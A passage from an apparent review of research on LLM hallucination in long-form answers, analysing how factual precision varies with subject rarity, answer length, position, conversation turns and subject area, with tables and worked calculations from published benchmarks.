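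Braslavski and colleagues extended the test beyond people to 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They ranked each kind of subject by page views and split the ranking into three tiers, each with a third of the total views. The top tier for rivers has 81 members, including the Rio Grande, while the bottom tier has thousands, such as the Pequonnock River. The table shows precision in English for GPT-5 and Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

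| Model and subject | Top tier | Bottom tier | Gap in points | Gap with search results added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 50% | 24 | 13 |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 63% | 25 | 14 |
| GPT-5, car models | 77% | 63% | 14 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B, rivers | 58% | 25% | 33 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, disasters | 72% | 43% | 29 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B, car models | 53% | 32% | 21 | 17 |

For the first three columns, each answer was checked against the subject's own Wikipedia page. For the last column, Braslavski and colleagues added other pages from a Wikipedia search. The gap shrank in every row, but most of the change for GPT-5 came from lower scores in the top tier, where its precision on rivers fell from 74% to 66%. Extra evidence can't make true claims false, so the added pages probably made the judging worse. The judge is given only five paragraphs per claim, and passages about other subjects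 had probably displaced useful ones. It is therefore unclear whether the narrower gaps are better estimates, or how much of the original gap came from missing evidence. Answers about rarer subjects still scored lower in every row.

The bottom tier also leaves out the most obscure subjects. Many of them have Wikipedia pages of only one or two sentences, too short to check an answer against, so Braslavski and colleagues removed them. This reduced the set of rivers with an English page from about 41,000 to under 18,000.

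Zhao and colleagues ran two rarity tests with eight models in each, and used their answer-level score for both. In the first, they sorted subjects into six groups by the order of magnitude of the name's perplexity. Every closed-book model did markedly worse on the rarer names, and Mixtral-8x22B and Claude 3 Opus had the largest drops. In the second, all eight models scored lower on subjects without a Wikipedia page, with the largest drops for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

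The answer-level score treats a refusal like an answer with an error in it, so part of these drops may be refusals. Claude 3 Opus declined about 16% of all prompts, and probably a larger share of those about obscure names. Refusals can explain less of the drop for GPT-4o, which declined 4.5%. Even if all of those refusals were for subjects without a Wikipedia page, they would make up only 9% of such subjects and could lower the score on them by at most nine points. The drops may also come from thinner evidence, which is harder to rule out. When a subject had a Wikipedia page, the judge's evidence included that page, but for other subjects it included only what else Google returned.

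### Why models make errors on rare subjects

During training, a model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely. A birthplace that appears only twice in the training text gets two such adjustments, compared with thousands for one that appears in thousands of documents, and the rest of the text keeps changing the same numbers. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through training and found that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicted whether the model recalled it correctly, a relationship that appeared early and grew stronger. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), rare facts often take disproportionately more data to learn.

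A weak memory need not produce errors. A model could write two sentences about an obscure chemist and stop. But a biography normally has dates, schools, employers and prizes, and a model that has read many biographies tends to supply them all. Suppose it knows a share *k* of the details it writes and guesses the rest, and a share *g* of the guesses turns out to have support. Its precision is then

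P = k + (1 − k)g

If *g*, the share of guesses that are correct, were 10% (a value chosen only for illustration), ChatGPT's 80% precision on the most common people would correspond to knowing 78% of the details it wrote, and its 16% on the rarest people to knowing 7%. If the model left out whatever it did not know, precision would stay near 100% for everyone and only the length of the biographies would vary.

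The figures from Braslavski and colleagues suggest that models shorten their answers only slightly when the subject is rare. GPT-5's answers contained about 30 claims on the most viewed rivers and 27 on the least viewed, a drop of a tenth, while precision fell by a third. Answers about rarer rivers and disasters also used a smaller vocabulary, as one would expect if the model was falling back on stock sentences.

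In a preliminary run reported in *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked three models for facts about the Donald L. Conner House, a listed historic building. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only five facts, which included none of these. GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as the architect and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma, but the reference pages contradict both details. The two errors are consistent with each other, since Goff taught architecture in Norman.

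Giordano and Razniewski prompt models for a list of facts instead of an article. They tell the model that a less popular subject might have only five or ten facts, and to return an empty list if it does not know the subject. In one part of the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Its precision on people was 69%, close to the 67% it scored on a random mix of subjects, but its recall was 13.5%, compared with 26.4% on the mix. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it give fewer facts about people, so the result does not test the effect of rarity, but it does show that a model can give fewer facts and lose recall instead of precision.

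Shared names also cause errors, because a model may describe a better-known namesake. Over 3,000 rivers with English Wikipedia pages do not have unique names, and eight are called the Colorado River. When Min and colleagues prompted for a biography of John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. Their annotators marked such claims as irrelevant, which counts against precision.

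### Accuracy and counts in the text

Most of the evidence linking accuracy to counts in training text comes from short questions. The closest evidence for longer answers is an audit in *Beyond Math and Code* by Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), who were looking for a training signal that was easy to compute. They audited 700 sentences that Llama-3.1-8B had written in answer to factual questions. For each sentence, a program picked out the two things that the sentence connected, such as a person and a city, and counted how often the words for both appear near each other in Wikipedia. At least four of the paper's authors, with web access, then judged whether the sentence was correct. The sentences were correct 24% of the time when the pair never appeared together, and 81% of the time when it appeared together at least 20 times.

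This audit measured correctness rather than support from a fixed set of pages, which is an advantage, but the direction of causation is unclear. If a model wrongly gives a scientist's birthplace as Lyon, the scientist and Lyon may never appear together because the claim is false. The low accuracy at zero co-occurrences would then be weak evidence of how well models learn rare facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* avoids this problem by counting facts known to be true, but it tested recall one fact at a time. Wikipedia is also only part of Llama's training data.

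A better test would be to count how often a subject is mentioned in the model's own training text, have the model write a paragraph about that subject, and check the claims. This is possible with OLMo-2 because its training text is public.

### When the model chooses the subjects

The results in *LLMPEDIA* cast doubt on the usual interpretation. Saeed and Razniewski sampled up to 200 of GPT-5-mini's articles at each distance from the one on Vannevar Bush and checked those whose subjects had a Wikipedia page. The last column below gives the lowest and highest possible share of false claims, assuming the judge's "supported" and "refuted" verdicts are right.

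| Links from the start | Subjects checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable | Possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0–6.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 1.1–15.5% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 0.6–19.7% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 1.4–27.4% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 1.2–31.0% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 1.0–44.0% |

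The supported share falls by 38 points between subjects one link away and subjects six links away, while the refuted share never exceeds 2%. A benchmark with only two verdicts would have shown errors rising from 6% to 44%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model makes no more false claims about distant subjects, and that the supported share falls because the evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge of them. They found a similar pattern when they compared subjects that GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B had all written about with samples from each model's whole output. The supported share was 8 to 15 points lower in the wider samples, but among claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, the share supported fell by at most 1.1 points.

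The figures do not establish that conclusion. If *r* is the refuted share, *u* the unverifiable share and *q* the share of unverifiable claims that are false, the true error rate is

e = r + qu

Nobody has measured *q*, the share of unverifiable claims that are false. If it is 10% at every distance, the error rate rises from 2.4% at one link to 5.3% at six. If it is 25%, the error rate rises from 3.0% to 11.8%. The error rate is the same at one link and six if *q* is about 2.6%, or one unverifiable claim in 39, and rises if *q* is any higher. Even this comparison favors Saeed and Razniewski, because the 2% at one link is based on only about two refuted claims, from ten articles with at most ten checked claims each. Starting from two links, where they checked 184 articles, the error rate rises if *q* is above 0.4%.

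The conclusion would follow if unverifiable claims were as accurate as those the evidence settled. At six links, the evidence refuted 1.0 of every 57 settled claims, or 1.8%. If the unverifiable claims had the same error rate, the overall rate would also be 1.8%, slightly below the 2.1% that the same method gives at one link.

Unverifiable claims are probably worse than that, since sources support many true details but rarely contradict invented ones. An article about a scientist may list the prizes she won, but not the ones she didn't. Claims are easy to contradict only when there is a single correct value, such as a year of birth, and a short page gives few of those. If a share *e* of claims are false and the evidence contradicts a share *d* of the false ones, the refuted share is *e* times *d*. Suppose *d* is 40% at two links and 10% at six. The refuted shares of 1.1% and 1.0% would then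 mean error rates of 2.8% and 10%. The refuted share can therefore stay level while errors become more common, if contradicting evidence also becomes scarcer.

A preliminary test in the same paper fits this explanation. Saeed and Razniewski ran GPT-5-mini with the settings they later used for the main run, but stopped after 5,000 articles and checked 500 of them. The evidence was enough to confirm or refute 94% of the claims, and it refuted 4.5%. In the main run, it was enough to confirm or refute 86% of the claims at two links, and it refuted 1.1%. The refuted share was about four times as high where the evidence was most complete, though the two samples may differ in other ways.

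Human checks of the judge do not help determine *q*. An annotator reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with 94% of the "unverifiable" ones, but saw only the evidence that the judge had used. The review therefore confirms that this evidence did not settle those claims, but does not show whether they are true.

### Subjects outside Wikipedia

Some of LLMpedia's other results do support Saeed and Razniewski. In a random sample of 1,000 subjects, 433 had no Wikipedia page. A search for other reputable websites found usable pages for 311 of these. Checked against those pages, 57.6% of the claims were supported, 0.6% were refuted and 41.8% were unverifiable.

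The share of supported claims for subjects without a Wikipedia page is well below the 68.4% for subjects with one, but the 68.4% comes from checking against Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski also checked the whole random sample against the other websites, which had usable pages for 779 subjects, and 56.5% of those claims were supported. Excluding the 311 subjects without a Wikipedia page leaves 468, and their supported share works out at about 56%. The missing Wikipedia page therefore made almost no difference when the judge used the same kind of evidence for both groups. Part of the drop that Zhao and colleagues found on subjects without a page may come from the evidence used to check the claims, though their models and subjects were different.

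Both comparisons leave out subjects for which the search found nothing usable, which were 28% of those without a Wikipedia page and 17% of those with one. These are presumably the most obscure subjects, and some may not exist, since the *LLMPEDIA* demonstration paper warns that the model sometimes invents subjects. The table of link distances also leaves out all claims about subjects without a Wikipedia page, which were about half of those sampled at six links.

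The choice of subjects probably matters as much as the evidence. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT people's names regardless of whether its training data covered them. GPT-5-mini wrote about subjects it had brought up itself while writing other articles, and it is more likely to bring up subjects that its training data covered. The subjects also depend on the model, since GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and Llama had only 7.3% of their subjects in common when they started from the same engineer. A model could be accurate about the obscure subjects it mentions unprompted but still make mistakes about the ones its users ask for. FActScore tests the kind of request users make when they ask a chatbot about a little-known relative or a local company.

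### What would settle the question

One approach is to check details that have a reference value even for obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues did this with river lengths, using a program to extract them from the answers and compare them with Wikidata.

| Model | Average error, top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7% | 11% | 63% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3% | 21% | 80% |
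| GPT-5 | 10% | 4% | 17% |

The two small models were clearly less accurate on rare rivers, and missing evidence cannot explain the difference. GPT-5's results are less regular. Percentages exaggerate errors on short rivers, and a single bad reference value can distort an average. Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long instead of 156, which would make a correct answer look wrong by more than 9,000%. But GPT-5's typical error also grew in kilometres, from 51 in the most popular tier to 99 in the least popular, even though less popular rivers are generally shorter. The error grew although GPT-5 seems to have left out some lengths it could not recall, since the comparison covers 420 of its answers in the least popular tier and 507 of Qwen's.

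River length is only one kind of detail, and researchers chose these subjects. For LLMpedia, *q* is still unknown. Specialists with access to archives, books and paid databases could check 200 unverifiable claims from articles two links from the start and another 200 from articles six links away. If they found 10% of each set to be false, the error rate would be between about 1.9% and 3.1% at two links and between 3.5% and 7.1% at six, allowing for sampling error. Those ranges do not overlap, so samples of that size could be large enough to detect a rise in errors if there is one. The specialists would also be unable to settle some claims, and would have to report how much the result depends on them.

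## Position in the answer and length of the answer

Later claims in an answer are supported less often than earlier ones, and long answers have lower factual precision than short ones. These two findings and a third, about long conversations, come from different comparisons, though people often treat them as one effect. A position effect is a difference between the start and end of the same answer. A length effect is a difference between short and long answers to the same prompt. A turn effect is a difference between the first reply in a conversation and later replies, which respond to new questions.

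To see how position and length relate, suppose that the claims in an answer have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ of having support. The answer's expected precision is their average:

P(n) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

If claims are less likely to be correct later in an answer, stopping earlier raises the average accuracy, so a position effect produces a length effect. A length effect can also occur without a position effect. For example, a request for 500 words might lead a model to write more loosely from the first sentence, lowering every claim's probability of being correct by the same amount. In conversations, position effects are also harder to isolate because the third question may be harder than the first.

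### Errors later in an answer

In their FActScore study, Min and colleagues sorted the claims in model-written biographies by relative position and found clearly lower precision in the later parts for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI. They suggest this happens because biographies usually open with nationality and profession, which appear more often in training data than the details that follow, and because an error early in the text can lead to others.

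Their annotators' labels give a rough idea of how often one error leads to another. If a model wrongly says that the invented chemist Ilona Berzsek taught at a certain university and then gives the year the university opened, annotators would mark the claim about the year as irrelevant. Nearly all the irrelevant claims by InstructGPT and ChatGPT depended on an earlier unsupported claim. Irrelevant claims made up 14.0% of InstructGPT's claims and 8.3% of ChatGPT's, while unsupported claims made up 43.2% and 27.5%. A little under a quarter of the irrelevant and unsupported claims taken together were therefore direct consequences of an earlier error. The true share is probably higher, because an early error can also make a later one more likely without making it irrelevant. This may have happened in GPT-5.4's answer about the Donald L. Conner House, which named the wrong architect and then the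 town where he taught.

The effect of position is hard to measure in biographies because the order of the facts is left to the model. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) fixed the order in advance in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They had a language model write five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia articles, then gave the questions to 16 small open models, both separately and combined into one long query. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. A judge compared each answer with a known correct one, so missing evidence cannot explain the drop.

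Position probably explains only part of those 21 points. A model that writes five questions about an article is likely to start with the most basic, so the fifth may be harder wherever it appears. If all five questions were equally hard and coming first did not lower accuracy, the models should have averaged about 51% when they received the questions separately. Most of the 16 models got between 30% and 50% right.

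### Errors late in long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that most of the four models they tested were least accurate at the end of a summary. How often the training data mention a fact should matter much less in summarisation, because the facts are in the prompt. The source documents were Wikipedia texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the long summaries ran from 200–250 words for the shortest texts to 1,600–2,000 for the longest. A program split each summary into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 by how strongly the best-matching part of the document implied it. The scores therefore measure faithfulness to the document, not whether the claims are true.

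Averaging the published scores over the eight document lengths gives these results for two of the models:

| Part of the summary | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Second fifth | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Third fifth | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Last fifth | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Llama's scores fell throughout the summary, with the largest drop at the end. Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to score lowest at the end. Mistral, the exception, often scored lowest at the beginning, so scores don't inevitably decline over a long text.

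Summaries might naturally put their most important and best-supported points first. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with summaries written by people. The scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's scores fell below 0.6 in the last part.

Yang and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. As the output grew, most of the models shifted attention towards the summary already written, while Mistral's attention stayed more even. This pattern fits the scores, but it is a correlation across four models that differ in many other ways.

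Cutting the document into pieces, summarising each one, and merging the results worked fairly well as a remedy. On texts of 7,000 tokens, this raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 and shrank the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10 points to 2. That is what one would expect if the model follows a long source less closely as it writes. Late errors in a closed-book biography must have some other cause, because the prompt contains no source.

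### Asking for more words

Zhao and colleagues, who built the BAFE judge, ran the most careful test of length. They had GPT-4o write about the same subjects and changed only the number of words requested, from 100 to 500. The subjects were the 183 people from FActScore and 140 things from LongFact, such as the Hendra virus and the Palace of Versailles. Precision on biographies was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. Over the same range, precision on the descriptions of things fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

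These averages understate how much worse the added text is, because each long answer also contains the easy opening material. Suppose that the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, and that a long answer is the short answer with more text at the end. If the short answer has L₁ words and precision P₁, and the long one has L₂ words and precision P₂, then

precision of the added text = (L₂P₂ − L₁P₁) / (L₂ − L₁)

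The figure for words 101 to 200 is (200 × 92.2 − 100 × 94.5) / 100, or 89.9%. For words 201 to 500, it is (500 × 90.5 − 200 × 92.2) / 300, or 89.4%.

| Part of the biography | Estimated precision | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–100 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Words 101–200 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| Words 201–500 | 89.4% | 10.6% |

The share of unsupported claims nearly doubles after the first 100 words and then hardly changes. Overall precision keeps falling up to 500 words mainly because the more accurate opening makes up a smaller and smaller part of the text. If the next 500 words were as accurate as words 201 to 500, a 1,000-word biography would still have a precision of about 90%.

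As precision falls, the number of errors grows faster than the length of the answer. On the same assumptions, a 500-word biography is five times as long as a 100-word one but has more than eight times as many unsupported claims. For the descriptions, the unsupported share rises from 1.9% in the first 100 words to an estimated 3.4% in the added 400.

The estimates do not depend much on the first assumption. If the second hundred words held only 80% as many claims as the first hundred, the estimated precision of the second hundred would be 89.3% instead of 89.9%. Sampling error matters a little more. If the 200-word score were half a point lower, the estimates for the two added parts would be 88.9% and 89.7%, and nearly all of the drop would still come after the first 100 words.

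The assumption that long answers extend short ones is more doubtful. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge. In GPT-4o's 100-word biography, he was Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. The 200-word version repeated this fact but changed the date to 2009, which is wrong. If this happens often, some of the extra errors in long answers are in material that the short answers also cover, and the added text is more accurate than the estimates suggest.

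The longer biography also said that Kakru's fairness had earned him respect among his peers. A judge may find no evidence for such praise, although it could well be true. Some of the decline with length could therefore come from vague filler rather than false statements.

### Whether early errors cause later ones

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the effect of length, all on biographies. One was error propagation, where a mistake early in the text leads to more mistakes later. They wrote each biography as a series of zeros and ones, with 1 for an unsupported claim, and measured the correlation between claims at different distances. If xₜ is the value for claim t, x̄ is the average for that biography and N is the number of claims, the correlation between claims k places apart is

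rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

where the upper sum runs over the N − k pairs and the lower one over all N claims. Because the formula subtracts each biography's own average, a person about whom the model is wrong throughout does not create a correlation.

The correlation was about 0.1 for adjacent claims and close to zero for claims further apart. For adjacent claims, it was similar in GPT-3.5 and 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, and neither showed a significant correlation between claims further apart.

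Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but a correlation of 0.1 matters more than it may seem to when errors are rare. If a share e of claims is unsupported, the chance that a claim is unsupported right after another unsupported claim is e + r₁(1 − e), where r₁ is the correlation between adjacent claims. With e at 9.5% and r₁ at 0.1, that chance is 18.6%, compared with 8.6% after a supported claim. An unsupported claim therefore roughly doubles the risk for the next one, but the effect is gone a claim or two later.

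The splitter may create part of even this short-range link. If it divides a wrong date of birth into a wrong day and a wrong year, one mistake becomes two adjacent errors. The method could also miss some real propagation. A wrong employer might cause an error six claims later in one biography and 20 claims later in the next, and this would barely show up in averages at fixed distances.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which GPT-4o continued each biography from either its original first sentence or a version of that sentence with falsified details.

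| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false details had almost no effect on what followed. One altered sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland, but in the next sentence GPT-4o described his long-running show on a Cleveland station. It also left out his date of birth, which it had got wrong in the original version. Such omissions may explain why precision was slightly higher after a false detail. Those continuations averaged 58.6 claims, compared with 60.4 in the original versions.

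The falsification was mild, however. Even in the altered sentences, 83% of the claims were supported, so most biographies still opened with the right person in the right profession. Changing a birth date by a year has little effect on the rest of a biography. Opening with the wrong profession, or with a different person of the same name, would probably affect it more.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers that contained errors, replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one, and had the models write the rest again. The share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the truth of the first fact seems to have mattered little, and the drop is not strong evidence that the first error caused the others. When asked for the first fact separately, the models got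 it right in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the original error was rarely a slip on something they knew.

It is less clear why any replacement should help. The models may build further claims around the fact they have written, true or false, and a replacement from outside would interrupt this. Some of the improvement may also come just from a second attempt at the continuation.

The best evidence that earlier errors cause later ones comes from tasks that involve no recall. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on problems whose full answer a program can compute. One task was to convert a DNA sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. They added or corrected errors in the letters a model had already written, then had it produce a later letter again. More errors in the earlier text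 made that letter less likely to be right, although the correct letter never depends on the model's earlier output. The share of errors in the whole output had about twice as much effect as the share in the last ten letters, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting them raised it.

A model can therefore become less accurate because the preceding text is full of mistakes, even if none of them is relevant to the next item. Zhao and colleagues' experiment would not have revealed this, because it changed about 14% of the claims in one sentence of a biography with more than 60 claims. But copying a long string of letters has its own difficulties, such as losing track of the position in the string, and the result may not apply to facts about a person.

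Runs of errors in ordinary answers are much weaker evidence that one error causes the next. In the five-question test, ul Islam and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row. But half of their topics came from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, and the results combine 16 models of different ability. Three errors in a row are a sign that the topic is obscure or the model is weak, and either would make a fourth error likely even if the earlier errors had no effect on it.

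### Whether the amount of earlier text matters

A model might also become less accurate simply because it has more text to take into account. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies in two sections and checked only the second, which was always 200 words about the person's career. The first section covered either early life or personal life, and its requested length ranged from 100 to 500 words.

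Precision on the career section hardly changed. It was 92.5% after 100 words about early life and 92.3% after about 400. After a section on personal life, it rose from 92.5% to 92.8%.

This may be a better test of error propagation than the falsified sentence. In another of their experiments, 400-word answers on early life or personal life had an average precision of only 82.5%. If the long opening sections were about as accurate, roughly one in six claims before the career section had no support, yet GPT-4o's precision in that section stayed above 92%. These errors were also GPT-4o's own, rather than planted by the researchers.

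The result covers only a few hundred words of earlier text, so it does not rule out an effect in a 2,000-word summary of a long document, where the model has to keep using the source as well as its own output. In the computed tasks, Amit and colleagues did find lower accuracy after longer output, even among outputs with the same share of earlier errors. About 95% of that drop came within the first 67 items.

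### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and has to add less certain details when it needs more words. They tested this by keeping each answer at 400 words and varying the number of topics. In one version, GPT-4o wrote one answer about a person's early life and another about their career. In the other, each answer covered both topics, with 200 words on each, and they ran it with the topics in both orders.

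| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.0% | 88.3% | 2.3 points |
| Early life and personal life | 82.5% | 85.4% | 2.9 points |

The difference for personal life and career was in the same range. All the answers were about the same length, so the difference is hard to explain by the amount of text or the room for errors to spread.

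If the longer treatment of a topic extends the shorter one, the formula for added text applies here too. By that formula, the second 200 words have a precision of about 83.8% for early life and career and 79.6% for early life and personal life, four to six percentage points below the first 200 words on the same topics.

This can be reconciled with the flat precision of ordinary biographies after word 200, because an ordinary biography can move on to a new topic when it runs out of reliable facts about the current one. Without such changes of topic, a gradual loss of reliable facts should have made words 201 to 500 less precise than words 101 to 200. But a 500-word biography may never spend 400 words on somebody's childhood. The basic facts go into the first 100 words, and the rest of the text can draw on several topics at a similar level of reliability.

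The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because it measures precision rather than what GPT-4o knows. The details that a model knows least about are often those with the least evidence online, so a true claim about someone's primary school is more likely to fail the check than a true claim about a famous job. Missing evidence could therefore account for some of the gap of two to three points. It could also account for some of the difference between topics, which is larger than the effect of length.

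Asking the model for each detail separately would be a more direct test. If it gave the right answer on its own but the wrong one in a long biography, lack of knowledge could not be the cause. Kakru's appointment looks like such a case, since GPT-4o gave 2010 in the short version and 2009 in the longer one. In ul Islam and colleagues' tests of small open models, 73% to 78% of facts had the same outcome in both formats, and more of these were wrong than right. Most of the remaining facts were right when the question came alone and wrong in the combined answer. Lack of knowledge therefore seems to account for most of the errors, but long answers also contain some mistakes about facts that the model can state correctly.

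Zhao and colleagues' experiments with altered openings, earlier sections and numbers of topics all used GPT-4o from August 2024 to write biographies, most of which it already wrote accurately. Early errors might lead to more later ones in a weaker model, or on a subject where half the early claims were wrong. The experiments also required GPT-4o to reach a set length. A model that could stop when it ran out of reliable details might lose little or no precision in its longer answers.

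### Later turns in a conversation

HalluHard seems to show the opposite. In this benchmark, a second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues found that error rates rose from turn to turn on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines. They attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since the same wrong citations often reappeared in later replies.

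Across the seven models tested, 137 of 1,860 wrong references in first replies to research questions reappeared later, or about 7%. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166). For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 3.9% (10 of 256).

Repeated references can probably explain only a small part of the errors in later turns. Fan and colleagues checked at most 1,000 claims per model from the second and third replies to research questions. If each repeated reference made one of these claims wrong, that would account for 3.4% of the claims for GPT-5.2 and 1% for Opus 4.5. Even without the repeated reference, the model might have cited a new one that was just as wrong, since more than 75% of these models' claims on research questions failed the check.

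The follow-up questions are another likely cause. The simulated legal user is prompted to ask a specific question that builds on the conversation so far. A first question about a general rule of evidence may therefore lead to one about a particular precedent, which the training data cover less. Harder follow-ups would raise error rates even if every earlier reply were correct.

Two other studies changed the history directly, which separates its effect from that of harder questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which examines tasks with many successive steps, varied the share of errors in a model's earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, beyond the decline caused by a long history alone, and this also happened in large models.

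*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) is closer to HalluHard because it tests long answers to questions that require specialised knowledge. Most models did worse on most measures in a conversation than on a single question. Hallucinations rose sharply when the researchers planted errors in the conversation history, and errors relevant to the question did the most harm. Models also hallucinated more when the same history appeared in one long prompt than when it was laid out as separate turns.

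An early error can matter much more when later text depends on it, which helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found so little propagation while studies of conversations find more. A false birthday at the top of a biography doesn't affect which films the person made, and GPT-4o can recall the films separately. In a HalluHard conversation, the simulated user reads the earlier replies before writing the next question. If the first reply cites a court case that does not exist, the next question may be about that case, and the model then has to correct itself or invent more details. HalluHard also requires citations, so a made-up source from the first reply can be reused in the third.

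In programming conversations, the error rate fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual input, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent code. A narrower programming task often involves working on code already in the conversation, whereas a narrower legal question tends to require rarer facts.

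The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because one invented function call fails a whole programming answer. Suppose each call has a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others. An answer with 20 calls would then fail 33% of the time, and one with 10 calls 18% of the time. Shorter answers in later turns could therefore lower the programming error rate even if the model were no more accurate per call. In the other three areas, the judge checks up to five claims per answer regardless of length, so shorter answers would not have the same effect.

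## Subject area, task and kind of claim

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on what people ask it to write, so no single rate describes the model. In the 2024 WildHallucinations tests, the evidence supported 94.6% of GPT-4o's claims about culture and entertainment but only 88.2% of its claims about people. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.3% and 58.9%.

### Subject areas

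Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each subject to one of 20 areas, and published separate scores for the five areas with more than 500 subjects. These are the results for five of their 15 models, leaving out refusals:

| Model | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94.4% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% |
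| Llama-3-70B | 81.5% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 89.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1% | 79.0% | 86.0% | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 81.6% |

Thirteen of the 15 models scored lowest on prompts about people. The other two, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, scored lowest on finance. Haiku did best on people, but it declined more than a quarter of all prompts and may have avoided the obscure people whom other models described wrongly.

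The gap between two models also depends on the subject area. Llama-3-70B beat Llama-3-8B by 14 points on people and by 4 on computing. Mistral-7B had the lowest overall score of the 15 models. It trailed Llama-3-8B by 8 points on people but was slightly ahead of it on computing.

One possible reason for these differences is that some areas contain more obscure subjects than others. Suppose a model has precision *a* on well-known subjects and *b* on obscure ones, whatever the area. If a share *r* of an area's subjects is obscure, the model's precision on that area is

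P = a − r(a − b)

If *a* were 95% and *b* were 80% (values chosen only for illustration), GPT-4o's scores would imply that 45% of the people were obscure, compared with 3% of the culture topics. Rarity could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if the share of obscure topics differed that much between the two areas.

The order of the areas doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it would be the same for every model if the formula were right. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points higher on culture than on finance, while Mistral-7B scored 5.3 points lower on culture, although both answered at least 95% of all prompts. Allowing for more than two levels of fame could explain the reversal. Culture might consist mostly of moderately well-known games and series that GPT-4o had learned about and Mistral-7B had not. The published scores by area don't separate famous subjects from obscure ones, so they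 can't settle this.

The kind of detail an area requires probably matters too. A biography needs dates, schools and employers, which nobody could guess from a person's name. Some of the computing subjects are very obscure software, such as AHKCvJoyInterface, but that name at least shows that the software is an interface, and a model can write several true sentences from that clue.

Studies of invented references find similar differences between academic fields. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), models invented 26.6% of references in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The paper attributes these differences to access, since AI research is mostly free online while structural engineering research appears mainly in subscription journals. The ranking of the fields fits this explanation, but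 there are only four fields, and the paper assumes, rather than measures, how well the training data cover each one.

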